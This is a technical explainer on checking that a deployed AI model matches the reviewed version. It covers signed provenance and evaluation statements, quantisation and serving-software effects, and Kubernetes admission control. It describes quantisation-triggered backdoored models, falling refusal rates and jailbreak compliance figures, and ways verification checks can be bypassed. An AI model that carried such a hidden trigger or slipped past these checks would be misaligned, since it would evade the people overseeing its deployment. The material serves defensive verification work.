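The reviewer should name one subject, the digest of the manifest for the whole release. If the reviewer listed the 80 weight files as separate subjects, a site could again mix files from two reviewed versions.

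### Four kinds of signed statement

An in-toto statement can contain almost any claim, so a site has to check what kind it has received. Four kinds are especially relevant to a reviewed model:

| Kind | Usual signer | What it claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build provenance | The build service | Where and how the service made the file, and from which source | Whether anyone reviewed the source or tested the result |
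| Verification summary | An organisation that has checked the other statements | The file passed or failed a named policy at a stated time | Whether the other statements were true |
| Vulnerability scan | Whoever ran the scanner | Which known flaws the scanner found | Flaws that nobody knew about on the day of the scan |
| Evaluation result | The tester | How the model performed in named tests | How it behaves outside those tests |

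SLSA defines formats for the first two. Its build levels, from 1 to 3, concern only how well the build process resists tampering. A Level 3 rating for a container image therefore doesn't indicate how the model it runs performs in a safety test.

A verification summary lets one organisation check a file on behalf of all 12 sites. That organisation collects the provenance, scan and evaluation statements, checks every signature, applies the policy and signs the result, so each site doesn't have to do this itself. In the current SLSA format, the summary identifies the verifier, the time, the policy and the statements that the verifier used. An auditor can use the digests of the policy and those statements to repeat the check later. But anyone who steals the verifier's key can approve any file for all 12 sites.

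Scan results go out of date quickly and depend on a scanner that hasn't been compromised. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, investigated a breach at the European Commission in March 2026 and assessed with high confidence that the attackers got in through the compromised version of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner whose tags they had moved. They stole about 91.7 GB of compressed data. A scanner that can steal data can also falsely report that a file is clean, so a scan statement should include the scanner's digest.

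### A signed evaluation result for the 12-site model

in-toto has a predicate for test results. According to its in-toto code library, the fields include the overall result, the configuration and lists of the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. This works well for ordinary software tests, but a safety evaluation also needs a threshold, a named reviewer and an expiry date. The developer and the reviewer can agree on their own predicate type that includes them. Here is a simplified example with shortened digests:

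```
subject       release manifest             sha256:c83a...19f4
claim type    safety evaluation, version 1
reviewer      Dana Reyes, Example Evaluations
test suite    cyber-misuse tasks 3.2       sha256:5d07...e1b8
conditions    image and start-up settings as in the manifest
result        PASSED (solved 9 of 200 tasks, limit 20)
tested        26-29 May 2026
signed        1 June 2026
expires       1 December 2026
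```

The score and the limit make the word PASSED meaningful. Here, a lower score is better because the tasks measure a dangerous ability. Chance also affects the score. If the model's true success rate were 10% and each task were an independent trial, the model would solve nine or fewer of the 200 tasks less than 1% of the time. With only 20 tasks and a limit of two, the same model would pass about two-thirds of the time.

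The digest of the test suite matters because developers can change a suite and keep its name. If they later remove the 50 hardest tasks from version 3.2 and still call it version 3.2, old and new results will look comparable when they aren't.

Each site then applies the following rule before it loads the model:

1. Compute the digests of the 80 weight files, the container image and the start-up settings, and compare them with the manifest.
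2. Compute the digest of the manifest and find a safety evaluation that names it as the subject.
3. Check the signature with the reviewer's public key, which the site obtained by a trusted route.
4. Confirm that the statement names the required test suite, that the result is PASSED and that the expiry date has not passed.
5. Check that the reviewer's list of withdrawn statements has not expired and does not include this one.
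6. Refuse to load the model if any step fails.

The reviewer's key must be different from the developer's. If the site accepted evaluations signed with the developer's key, anyone who stole that key could both release an altered model and approve it.

The rule has to require a PASSED statement rather than only check for a FAILED one. An attacker who controls the site's connection can hide a FAILED statement, and a site that only checks for failures would then load the model. If a PASSED statement is required, hiding statements can only stop a model from loading.

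An old pass can remain valid after a later failure. Suppose Reyes tests the same weights again in August with better tools, and the model solves 31 tasks, enough to fail. The June statement still has a valid signature and four months left before it expires, so the sites will keep accepting it unless she withdraws it.

### When a build service signs code that nobody reviewed

The example assumes that the reviewer tested the files the developer released. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, customers received software that differed from what the company's programmers had written. SLSA explains that the attackers broke into the build platform and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. The company then signed the result as usual. SignPath, which sells signing services, notes in its post *SLSA in Enterprise Environments* that the tampered release passed signature checks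 because the signature was valid.

A reviewer would have found nothing wrong in the source code. The finished program contained the malicious code, but a reviewer who tested the program might still have missed it. The security company FireEye reported that the malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, longer than many tests last. In that case, the reviewer would have signed a statement naming the digest of the tampered program, and every site's check would have passed.

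A recorded digest exposes only tampering that happens after the review. A second team can detect earlier tampering by building the program from the same source on separate machines and comparing the results. This works only if the program's builds are identical each time.

### When reviewers read the source and sites run the package

Attackers don't need to break into a build service if they can publish packages directly. In 2018, an attacker targeted event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, through a smaller package it depended on. According to SLSA, the attacker controlled the smaller package and published a malicious version that didn't match its public source code. Anyone who reviewed only the source code would have missed the malicious code that users installed.

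Provenance would have shown that the package did not come from the expected build service or did not match its source. According to SLSA, catching this requires applying the framework to each dependency separately, because a program's SLSA level does not cover the packages it relies on. The container image in the 12-site example could easily contain hundreds of dependencies.

Files can also change between approval and release. SLSA recommends that code-hosting platforms cancel all approvals whenever someone modifies a proposed change. An approval that names a digest has the same effect automatically, because modified files have a different digest. The reviewer should therefore sign a statement that names the finished image's digest and also record which source code they read.

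### When a developer evaluates one model and releases another

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. It also publicised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to a different version, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Meta's announcement described that version as an experimental chat version, but a reader could easily have assumed the score applied to the weights they could download.

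LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a customised model, optimised for human preference. It then added the public version to its rankings, where it came 32nd, while the experimental version had been second. The problem was that two sets of weights shared most of a name, although Meta had partly disclosed the difference and there was nothing wrong with the votes.

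If LMArena's listing had included a digest of the weights it tested, anyone could have checked the public files against that digest. But evaluators often test a model by sending questions to the developer's server, without ever having the weights. They can copy the developer's digest into their report, but they can't confirm that the server used those weights. Their signature would show only that a service with a given name gave the reported answers on the reported dates.

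The simplest solution is to give the evaluator a copy of the weights and let them compute the digest before they start. Developers may refuse if the weights are secret. Another option is to run the evaluation inside protected hardware that can confirm which files it loaded. Failing that, the evaluator can repeat part of the test on the released model. A large drop in the results, like the one for Maverick, would be strong evidence of a mismatch, but similar results would not prove that the weights were the same.

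### What rules and guidance require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form asks for evidence of a model's provenance and authenticity, where available, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the files or the web address if the model is an online service. The address is much weaker evidence because the developer can replace the model behind it at any time.

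The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models and update it if they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its conclusions. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

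The developer has to decide which changes are material. This can't be determined from the digest, because even a trivial edit changes it. But the developer could require a decision whenever the digest changes, with a named person signing either a new evaluation or a statement explaining why the old one still applies.

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. Under the code, developers should publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can check them. They should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. Organisations that plan to use a released model should rerun the evaluations themselves, which would have revealed the gap between the two versions of Maverick. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification,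 TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223.

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-218A, its guidance on secure development of generative AI. SP 800-218A recommends that developers provide hashes or digital signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, and that users verify a model's integrity and provenance before using it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. Both documents are voluntary for private companies.

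These documents call for hashes and repeated testing, but treat them as separate tasks. A developer could therefore publish the correct hash of one version and a genuine evaluation of another. The 12 sites can link the two by requiring, in their contracts with the developer, that the evaluator compute the hash of the tested files and include it in every evaluation report.

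## Does a converted, quantised or rebuilt copy still count as reviewed?

A reviewer's statement gives the digest of particular files, but many sites have to convert those files before they can run them. A site that accepts only the reviewed digest would have to reject its own converted files, even if the conversion was harmless. Exempting converted files from the check would let any file through. The site therefore has to know what the conversion did and be able to confirm it.

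### Why sites change files

Cloud systems use different disk formats, so EGI converts virtual machine images where necessary as it copies them to providers. Docker runs a container image as a stack of layers, while Singularity, which is common in research computing, can start from an ordinary folder that contains all the files. CERN's unpacking service converts each Docker image into both forms, according to *CernVM-FS Container Image Integration* (Mosciatti, Blomer and colleagues, 2020). A site with ARM processors needs a separate build of the image, because programs compiled for Intel-type processors don't run on them directly.

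Sites change weights mainly to save memory and time. A site with eight GPUs may rearrange the 80 weight files into eight, so that each GPU loads one. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. At 4 bits it takes up 35 GB and fits on one, which also removes the delay of sending data between GPUs. A site may also compile the model, translating its calculations into instructions for one type of accelerator (a processor for AI work, such as a GPU).

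| Change | Effect on the content | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Disk-image conversion, container unpacking, moving weights between files | Lossless: the same content in a new arrangement | Reverse the conversion, or compare the content piece by piece |
| Building an image from source, including for another processor | Deterministic at best: the same source and tools give the same bytes | Have a second party repeat the build |
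| Quantisation, compilation for one accelerator | Lossy: the numbers or the arithmetic change | Test the resulting model |

Simple quantisation is deterministic, so a second party can confirm that a compressed file came from the reviewed weights. This doesn't show whether the compressed model behaves like the original, because quantisation is also lossy.

### Checking a lossless conversion

A site can check a converted disk image by converting it to raw format, which contains every byte the virtual machine would see on its disk, and comparing the hash of the result with the reviewer's. The reviewer has to record the hash of the raw disk in advance. Some formats round up the disk size, so the reviewer and the site also need to agree on how to treat empty space at the end.

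For an unpacked container image, the site compares individual files. This is easy in CernVM-FS because it names stored files by their hashes, so identical files in Docker's layers and Singularity's folder refer to the same stored copy. But file hashes do not cover ownership and permissions, and a mistake there could give a user control of programs that the reviewer expected to be protected.

Weight files contain tensors, which are named arrays of numbers. Moving tensors from 80 files to 8 changes the digest of every file but not the tensors. If the reviewer publishes a digest for each tensor, covering its name, shape, number format and values, the site can recompute these digests from its own files.

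Converting weights from the usual 16-bit formats to 32-bit is also lossless, because every value in them has an exact 32-bit equivalent, but the reverse conversion discards digits.

### How often container images rebuild identically

If a site builds the container image itself, a second party can check it by repeating the build, but the digests seldom match. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build an image twice from each of 2,000 GitHub projects, using the same tools. Only 1,123 projects produced an image. Of these, 30 (2.7%) gave the same digest both times. Another 209 (18.6%) matched after Solarin fixed the timestamps that the tools write, and 884 (78.7%) still differed. The images often contained log files (43% of the cases examined), caches or small databases (37%) and compiled files (20%) that changed between builds.

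Many of these differences are harmless. Solarin rebuilt the official image for the Go programming language and found that two of its five layers didn't match the published ones. Their sizes differed by nine and two bytes, and Solarin attributes the mismatches to timestamps and other metadata. But the digest comparison fails whether the cause is a timestamp or a backdoor, so someone has to examine each difference.

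Old images are even harder to rebuild. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tried to rebuild 5,298 images that GitHub users had built successfully in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built, but none had its original digest. Of the about 1,100 they could compare with the originals, only four had identical contents in every file, and 70 had the same version of every software package.

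The usual advice is to request fixed versions of all packages instead of the latest ones. Malka and colleagues found that following this and similar advice explained only about 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact versions. A developer who wants others to repeat a build should archive copies of the packages, and whoever repeats it should rebuild the image soon after the review.

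Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) found in *They don't care about this* that 91% of 115 deployments in trusted execution environments were not reproducible, although such software should be a favourable case. These environments are hardware-protected areas that can report the digest of the program inside them, and an outsider needs to trace that digest to source code to know what it means. About 80% of the deployments lacked source code, a reference build or both, so an outsider couldn't attempt a proper comparison.

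### Rounding four weights to 4 bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a shared scale for converting it back. With 4 bits, the whole numbers can run from −8 to 7. If w is the original weight and s is the scale, the program computes

q = round(w / s)   and later restores   w′ = s × q

Here are four weights with a scale of 0.1:

| Original weight w | Stored number q | Restored weight w′ | Error w′ − w |
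|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Each rounding error here is at most 0.05, half the scale. If the model multiplies each weight by 1 and adds the results, it now gets 0.50 instead of 0.55. Nobody can undo the rounding, because a weight of −0.04 would also have become 0.

A common 4-bit format also stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group of 64 weights. This adds half a bit per weight, so the total is 4.5 bits. If the 400 GB model has 16-bit weights, it shrinks to about 113 GB.

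Rounding to the nearest number is easy to repeat. Other methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to help choose the stored numbers. Someone repeating the conversion then needs the same text, program version and settings to get the same file.

### Effects on capability

Quantisation often has little effect on standard test scores. *Optimizing AI Inference* reports that Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. An 8-bit floating-point format made no measurable difference. An 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, and 4-bit integer weights often did about as well as the 8-bit formats.

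How much accuracy a quantised model keeps also depends on the method. In tests of six 4-bit methods, *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that one version of AWQ often stayed within 2.5% or 5% of the original accuracy, while the others did much worse on most tasks. The larger models, with about 7 billion parameters, generally withstood quantisation better than the smaller ones. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) classes a compressed model as risky if it keeps less than 97% of the original's accuracy. On one 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, five methods kept between 94.5% and 97.1% on reasoning tests.

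Results are less reassuring for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered when a tool failed. Whether 8-bit or 4-bit did better depended on the model and the wording of the instructions.

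According to the same study, such comparisons are often flawed because researchers test recovery only on tasks that a model completes when nothing goes wrong. If the 4-bit version completes fewer tasks under those conditions, the two versions are tested on different sets of tasks. A reviewer should therefore give both versions the same full set.

### Effects on refusals

Quantising a model can make it more willing to help with harmful requests even when it still does well on ordinary tasks. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models in up to nine formats each, 51 combinations in all. In nine of these, answer quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the baseline, while the share of harmful requests refused fell by at least ten points. The largest drop in refusals was 68 points, for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model compressed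 with GPTQ. Its quality score rose by eight points, so a site that checked only quality would have approved it.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions had this problem, but none of the 8-bit versions did. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, and language models did all the grading. When a second language model regraded 11,470 answers, all the dangerous combinations stayed in the same category.

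Quantisation can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters the same prompts before and after quantisation. The original Llama 3.2 complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which use special wording to get around safety training, while the 4-bit version complied with 34.8%. The two versions differed on 67 prompts, and only the original complied on 54 of these. If quantisation had no overall effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

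The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not simply become safer. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5 changed in the opposite direction on this test, with harmful answers rising from 18.0% to 24.2% by the automated judge's count. The third model, Qwen3, showed no significant change in either test.

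Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, which on average had almost no effect on compliance. Reversing the sign of every rounding error tended to reverse the change in behaviour, so the direction of the change depended on the pattern of errors. Even with half the rounding error, Llama 3.2 complied 5.8 points less often, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text barely changed.

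This may help explain why studies disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refuse harmful requests 23 points less often, while Kaya found no significant change from AWQ in a model of the same size. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make the compressed files. A site therefore can't assume its own AWQ version is safe just because someone else's passed.

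To test a quantised copy, the reviewer has to compare its rate of harmful answers with the original's over hundreds of prompts, rather than compare answers one by one. Only 7% to 35% of the answers from Kaya's 8-bit models were identical to the original's, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the 400 GB model, which would have about 50 times as many weights as the largest model Kaya tested. A dishonest developer could also exploit quantisation. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised. A reviewer who tested only the original would approve such a model, and an honest site would then activate the bad behaviour by quantising it.

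### The same weights under different software

Behaviour can change even if all the weight files are identical. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results from the conversation in a memory area called the KV cache. Some serving software (the program that loads the weights and answers requests) can compress this cache to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused 320 harmful requests with different amounts of compression:

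| Model | No compression | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

A check of the weights would pass in every column. The manifest in the 12-site example includes the start-up settings, so it would reveal a site that had turned on 2-bit compression through those settings.

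Compiling a model can change its output slightly because the compiler may reorder additions for speed, and computers round after each addition. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

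Anthropic had more serious problems in August and September 2025. The company runs its Claude models on three types of hardware: NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made answers worse:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic does not say whether those servers used the same weights.
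- On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave high probabilities to words that should hardly ever appear. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in the TPU compiler. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable words, and this sometimes returned completely wrong results.

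The compiler bug was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround for another problem had been hiding it. That problem arose because the calculation mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so its parts could give different results for which word was most probable, and that word was sometimes dropped. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

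Neither TPU bug affected customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, so answer quality depended on where people used the model. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it has since developed more sensitive tests and will run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Different software does not always change behaviour this much. Kaya ran two of the original models in two different programs and found no significant difference in how often they complied. For the 12 sites, the container image's digest covers the serving software and any compiler inside the image, but not the processor or its driver, so each hardware type needs at least a short test of its own.

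### Four rules for accepting a changed copy

| Rule | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer converts the files centrally and signs every variant | Making, storing and testing each variant | A mistake reaches every site that uses the variant |
| Sites accept signed statements from a trusted converter | Protecting the converter and its key | A faulty or compromised converter certifies the wrong output |
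| A second party repeats the conversion and compares | Another set of machines and complete instructions | Harmless differences prevent a match |
| The reviewer tests the variant again | A new evaluation for each variant | The test misses a small or unexpected change |

Central conversion is the simplest rule for sites, because they can check the variant's digest in the usual way. CERN's service already converts container images centrally, and developers can do the same for quantised models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares NVIDIA's 16-bit and 4-bit versions of its own models under the same serving settings. It summarises accuracy as a median across benchmarks, which could hide a large drop in one of them, so a safety review should list each result separately.

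If the developer cannot make every variant, a trusted converter can sign a statement that links the input to the output. It can use the same form as the evaluation statement described earlier:

```
subject       4-bit release manifest       sha256:71be...d04a
claim type    conversion, version 1
input         reviewed release manifest    sha256:c83a...19f4
program       quantiser 2.1                sha256:e590...3b7c
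settings      4 bits, groups of 64, round to nearest
signed        3 June 2026
```

This statement shows where the 4-bit weights came from. It must not carry over the reviewer's PASSED result, since the 4-bit model may refuse fewer harmful requests.

A site might not want to rely on the converter's word. *Kettle* (2026) describes attested builds, in which the program runs inside a trusted execution environment and the hardware signs a record of its inputs and outputs. Nobody has to repeat the build, but the site must trust the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses a similar record, which contains digests of the source code and build settings and a measurement of the finished program. The source code can stay secret, which would suit a developer who does not publish weights. But the hardware can accurately record a faulty conversion, so someone still has to review the converter.

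A mathematical proof could replace trust in hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies this idea to compilers. The computer that compiles the code also produces a proof that it ran the stated compiler correctly. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the program alone, so this method would be a poor choice for hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

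Repeating the conversion works well for simple quantisation, which needs little more than the weights, the program and the settings. It works poorly for container images because they rarely rebuild identically, so sites should run the reviewed image itself wherever they can.

Suppose eight of the 12 sites can run the original weights as they are, one rearranges them into eight files, and three need a 4-bit version. The site that rearranges them can compare tensor digests and needs no new review. The developer makes one 4-bit version for the other three sites, and the reviewer tests it with the original tasks and enough harmful requests to detect a change in refusals. If each of these sites made its own version, repeating the four-day evaluation for all three would take the reviewer about 12 days instead of four.

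The link between input and output is also useful after a recall. If the reviewer withdraws her approval of the original weights in August, the three sites won't find the digest of those weights among their own files. But the conversion statement lists that digest as the input, so their software can stop the 4-bit version too.

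## When should a site check its copy?

A site can check a model when it downloads the files, when someone starts a job that uses them, whenever the machine reads them from disk, or when the weights enter GPU memory. Each check can detect only changes made before it. In the 12-site example, if a site verified all 80 weight files on Monday and an intruder changed one on Tuesday, a job could load the altered file on Thursday.

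| Moment | What the site checks | What can still change afterwards | Cost for the 400 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Every file against the signed manifest | Files on disk, and which files a job uses | 40 seconds at 10 GB/s, once per version |
| Admission of a job | The digest, signatures and signed statements of the container image | Files on disk, and anything the program fetches later | Up to a few seconds per job, and a service that has to stay available |
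| Reading from disk | Each block against a stored hash tree | Data already in memory | About 3 GB of extra storage, and some processor time for each read |
| Entry into GPU memory | The weights as loaded | The weights in memory, and the program that uses them | A second published digest, and hashing at every load |

A site that checks its copy only at download relies on its own disks and staff to keep the copy unchanged afterward. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking before every use because insiders can alter files too. They cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

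### One admission decision in Kubernetes

Kubernetes starts containers in units called Pods, on a group of machines called a cluster. A request to start a Pod goes to the cluster's API server. Before accepting the request, the API server can pass it to an admission controller, a program that can edit or refuse it.

Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes an admission controller that checks images. Suppose an operator at one of the 12 sites requests the image lab/model-server:1.4:

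1. The API server sends the request to the controller.
2. The controller looks up the tag 1.4 in the registry, finds the digest sha256:94a0...ea1a and puts it in the request.
3. It selects every site rule that matches the image, such as a rule for all images whose names start with "lab/".
4. It fetches the signatures and signed statements for that digest. By default, it looks for them next to the image in the registry.
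5. It checks the signatures against the keys or login identities in the rules, and checks the statements against any conditions there, such as a result of PASSED.
6. If the image satisfies all the matching rules, the API server accepts the Pod, and a machine in the cluster downloads the image by its digest. Otherwise, the API server refuses the request and gives a reason.

To require signatures from both the developer and the reviewer, a site has to write two rules, one for each signer. An image has to satisfy every rule that matches it, but a signature from any one of the signers listed in a rule is enough to satisfy that rule. If the site lists both signers in one rule, an image with only the developer's signature will pass.

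Conditions on a statement's contents are optional. If the site leaves them out, the controller checks only that a statement of the right kind exists and has a valid signature, so a signed safety evaluation with the result FAILED would satisfy the rule.

By default, Sigstore's controller refuses images that match no rule. But it checks only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) labelled for checking, so a job in an unlabelled namespace can run any image. An administrator can instead have it check every namespace that isn't explicitly excluded, though Sigstore warns that this can cause problems in the namespaces that Kubernetes itself uses.

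Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* documents another admission controller. Its sample rules need changes before a site uses them. One sample requires a signed vulnerability scan but uses the "Audit" setting, which records a violation and still lets the Pod start. Several samples apply only to new Pods. Kubernetes also lets users change the image of an existing Pod, so the site's rules should cover updates too.

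Someone with administrator access to a machine can avoid admission control by using a "static Pod", which Kubernetes starts directly from a file on the machine's disk. The API server receives only a copy of the Pod's description, and Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* points out that changes to this copy don't affect the Pod itself.

### Why the checked digest must be the one that runs

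The controller checks the image, but a different program downloads it later on the machine that will run it. If the request still contains only the tag, that program looks up the tag again. If someone has moved the tag to another image in the meantime, the site will run an image that the controller didn't check.

The request therefore has to contain the digest that passed the check. Kyverno adds this digest by default. The verification functions in software company SUSE's admission controller return the digest of the image they checked, and whoever writes the site's rule has to make sure that the container starts from that image.

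The controller also has to look up the tag only once, because a malicious registry or proxy could return different images for repeated requests with the same tag. Nirmata (2022), Kyverno's main maintainer, describes a flaw, since fixed, that allowed this attack.

The image's digest doesn't cover the start-up settings in the request. The site should compare these settings with those in the 12-site manifest, using a rule in Sigstore's controller, which can check the Pod's whole description.

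### When the verifier is unreachable

If the controller crashes or can't reach the registry, the site can either refuse new Pods (failing closed) or admit them unchecked (failing open). The API server fails closed by default. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that Gatekeeper, another admission controller, changes this default to failing open, so the cluster doesn't enforce its rules during an outage. Gatekeeper's later audit should find any Pods that broke the rules, but by then an unreviewed model could have been answering users for some time.

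If a controller fails open, an attacker can bypass its checks by disabling it. Kubernetes (2022) notes that failing closed prevents this but can disrupt the cluster, and suggests failing closed only for the most critical checks. The image check is one of these for a site that has promised to run only reviewed models.

A controller that fails closed can also prevent its own repair. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells an outage reported by the company Jetstack, in which the cluster couldn't restart the controller without the controller's own approval. Running several copies of the controller helps but isn't always enough. Notist's *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, an engineer's talk, describes an incident in which at least two copies of the Kyverno controller were running but weren't enough when one zone of a cloud provider was faulty.

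Kubernetes recommends exempting the controller's own namespace from its checks so that the controller can restart. Anyone who can start Pods in that namespace can then run an unchecked image, so the site should limit that access to very few people.

A slow check can be as disruptive as a failed one because the request has to wait. Kubernetes advises that admission checks should typically take milliseconds, but some of Kyverno's sample policies allow 15 seconds because the controller may need to contact a registry.

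A site with only a few approved images has a simpler option. It could verify the signatures in advance and write a basic Kubernetes rule that accepts only the approved digests. The API server can evaluate this rule itself, without a separate controller. Pods would still start during a registry outage if the machine already had the image. The site would have to update the list of digests whenever the reviewer approved or withdrew a version.

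A verifier outage doesn't stop Pods that are already running. If a container crashes, Kubernetes can restart it within its Pod without a new admission check. But if a machine fails, its Pods need replacements on other machines, and the API server treats each replacement as a new request.

### Weights delivered as image volumes

If the developer stores the weights in a registry as an OCI artefact, Kubernetes can attach them to a Pod as a folder called an image volume. The site can then check the weights' digest before the Pod starts. Image volumes became stable in Kubernetes version 1.36, released on 22 April (Kubernetes, 2026).

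The admission rule has to look for that digest in the right place. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists the attached content under `volumes`, separately from the containers, and refers to it by tag. A shortened request for the 12-site model could look like this:

```
containers:
- name: server
  image: lab/model-server@sha256:94a0...ea1a
volumes:
- name: weights
  image:
    reference: lab/model-weights:1.4
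```

The program has a digest here, but the weights have only a tag. Kyverno's sample rules go through the list of container images, so a similar rule might check the program and skip the weights. The site can test for this by requesting a Pod with an approved program and unsigned weights. The controller should refuse the request.

It has also been hard to find out afterwards which weights a Pod received. Kubernetes reports the digest of each container image in a running Pod's status, but it did not do the same for image volumes. *KEP-5365* (2025) describes this gap and proposes a feature that adds the missing digest. The feature was experimental in version 1.36. It moved to beta for version 1.38 on 15 September 2026 and will be on by default in that version. The digest comes from the machine's own software, and a bug could make it wrong, according to the proposal.

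### Weights that the program fetches itself

Many sites don't package weights as artefacts. According to DevOpsCube's *Mount OCI Image as Volume in Kubernetes Pods*, language models often come from cloud storage or other addresses. When the program starts, it reads an address from its settings and downloads the weights.

The admission check finishes before the program starts downloading its weights. Even if the image has the right digest, a valid signature and a PASSED evaluation, the program can still load whatever weights are at the download address. Red Hat adds that some programs stream weights or swap individual layers while they run. In April 2025, it described using admission controllers to verify models as a future possibility.

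The program can check the weights itself before it answers requests. The container image can contain the 80 weight digests, so the reviewer approves them together with the code that compares them. (It can't contain the digest of the release manifest, because the manifest includes the image's own digest.) If the digests are in a separate settings file, the site has to protect that file as carefully as the weights.

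The site can also run the check in a separate container that downloads the weights, verifies them and exits. Kubernetes starts the model server only if this container succeeds. The server should have read-only access to the weights folder and no way to download other weights. If the server later loads adapters or replaces layers, each of these loads needs its own check.

### Checking each block as it is read

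Linux has two features, dm-verity and fs-verity, that check data as the machine reads it from disk. Both use a Merkle tree like the one described earlier, but with more branches. A block is usually 4,096 bytes and a SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so each block of the tree holds 128 digests. The tree for a disk volume with 400 GB of weights would have these levels:

```
data blocks       97,656,250
tree, level 1        762,940
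tree, level 2          5,961
tree, level 3             47
top block                  1
```

The tree takes up about 3.15 GB on disk, and the machine keeps a trusted digest of its top block. When a program reads some weights, the kernel (the core of the operating system) hashes the data and checks the result against the tree. If they don't match, the program receives an error instead of the altered data.

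dm-verity protects a whole disk volume, which has to be read-only. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* explains that the trusted digest is the only thing that authenticates the volume. It should come from a verified boot process, in which each program checks the next one before starting it. An administrator who can set up the volume with a different digest can substitute different weights, so dm-verity protects against a tampered disk but not a dishonest administrator.

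Some dm-verity settings weaken the protection. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel verifies a block only the first time a program reads it, so it can miss changes made while the machine is running. With `ignore_corruption`, it logs the mismatch but still gives the program the bad data. dm-verity can store extra data for repairing damaged blocks, and it checks each repaired block's hash before using the block.

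fs-verity protects individual files, which is convenient if a site often adds and removes models. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, turning it on builds a tree for the file and makes the contents read-only. Building the tree can take a long time for a large file. After that, a program can obtain the file's digest almost instantly, whatever its size, because the kernel checks the contents during each read from disk.

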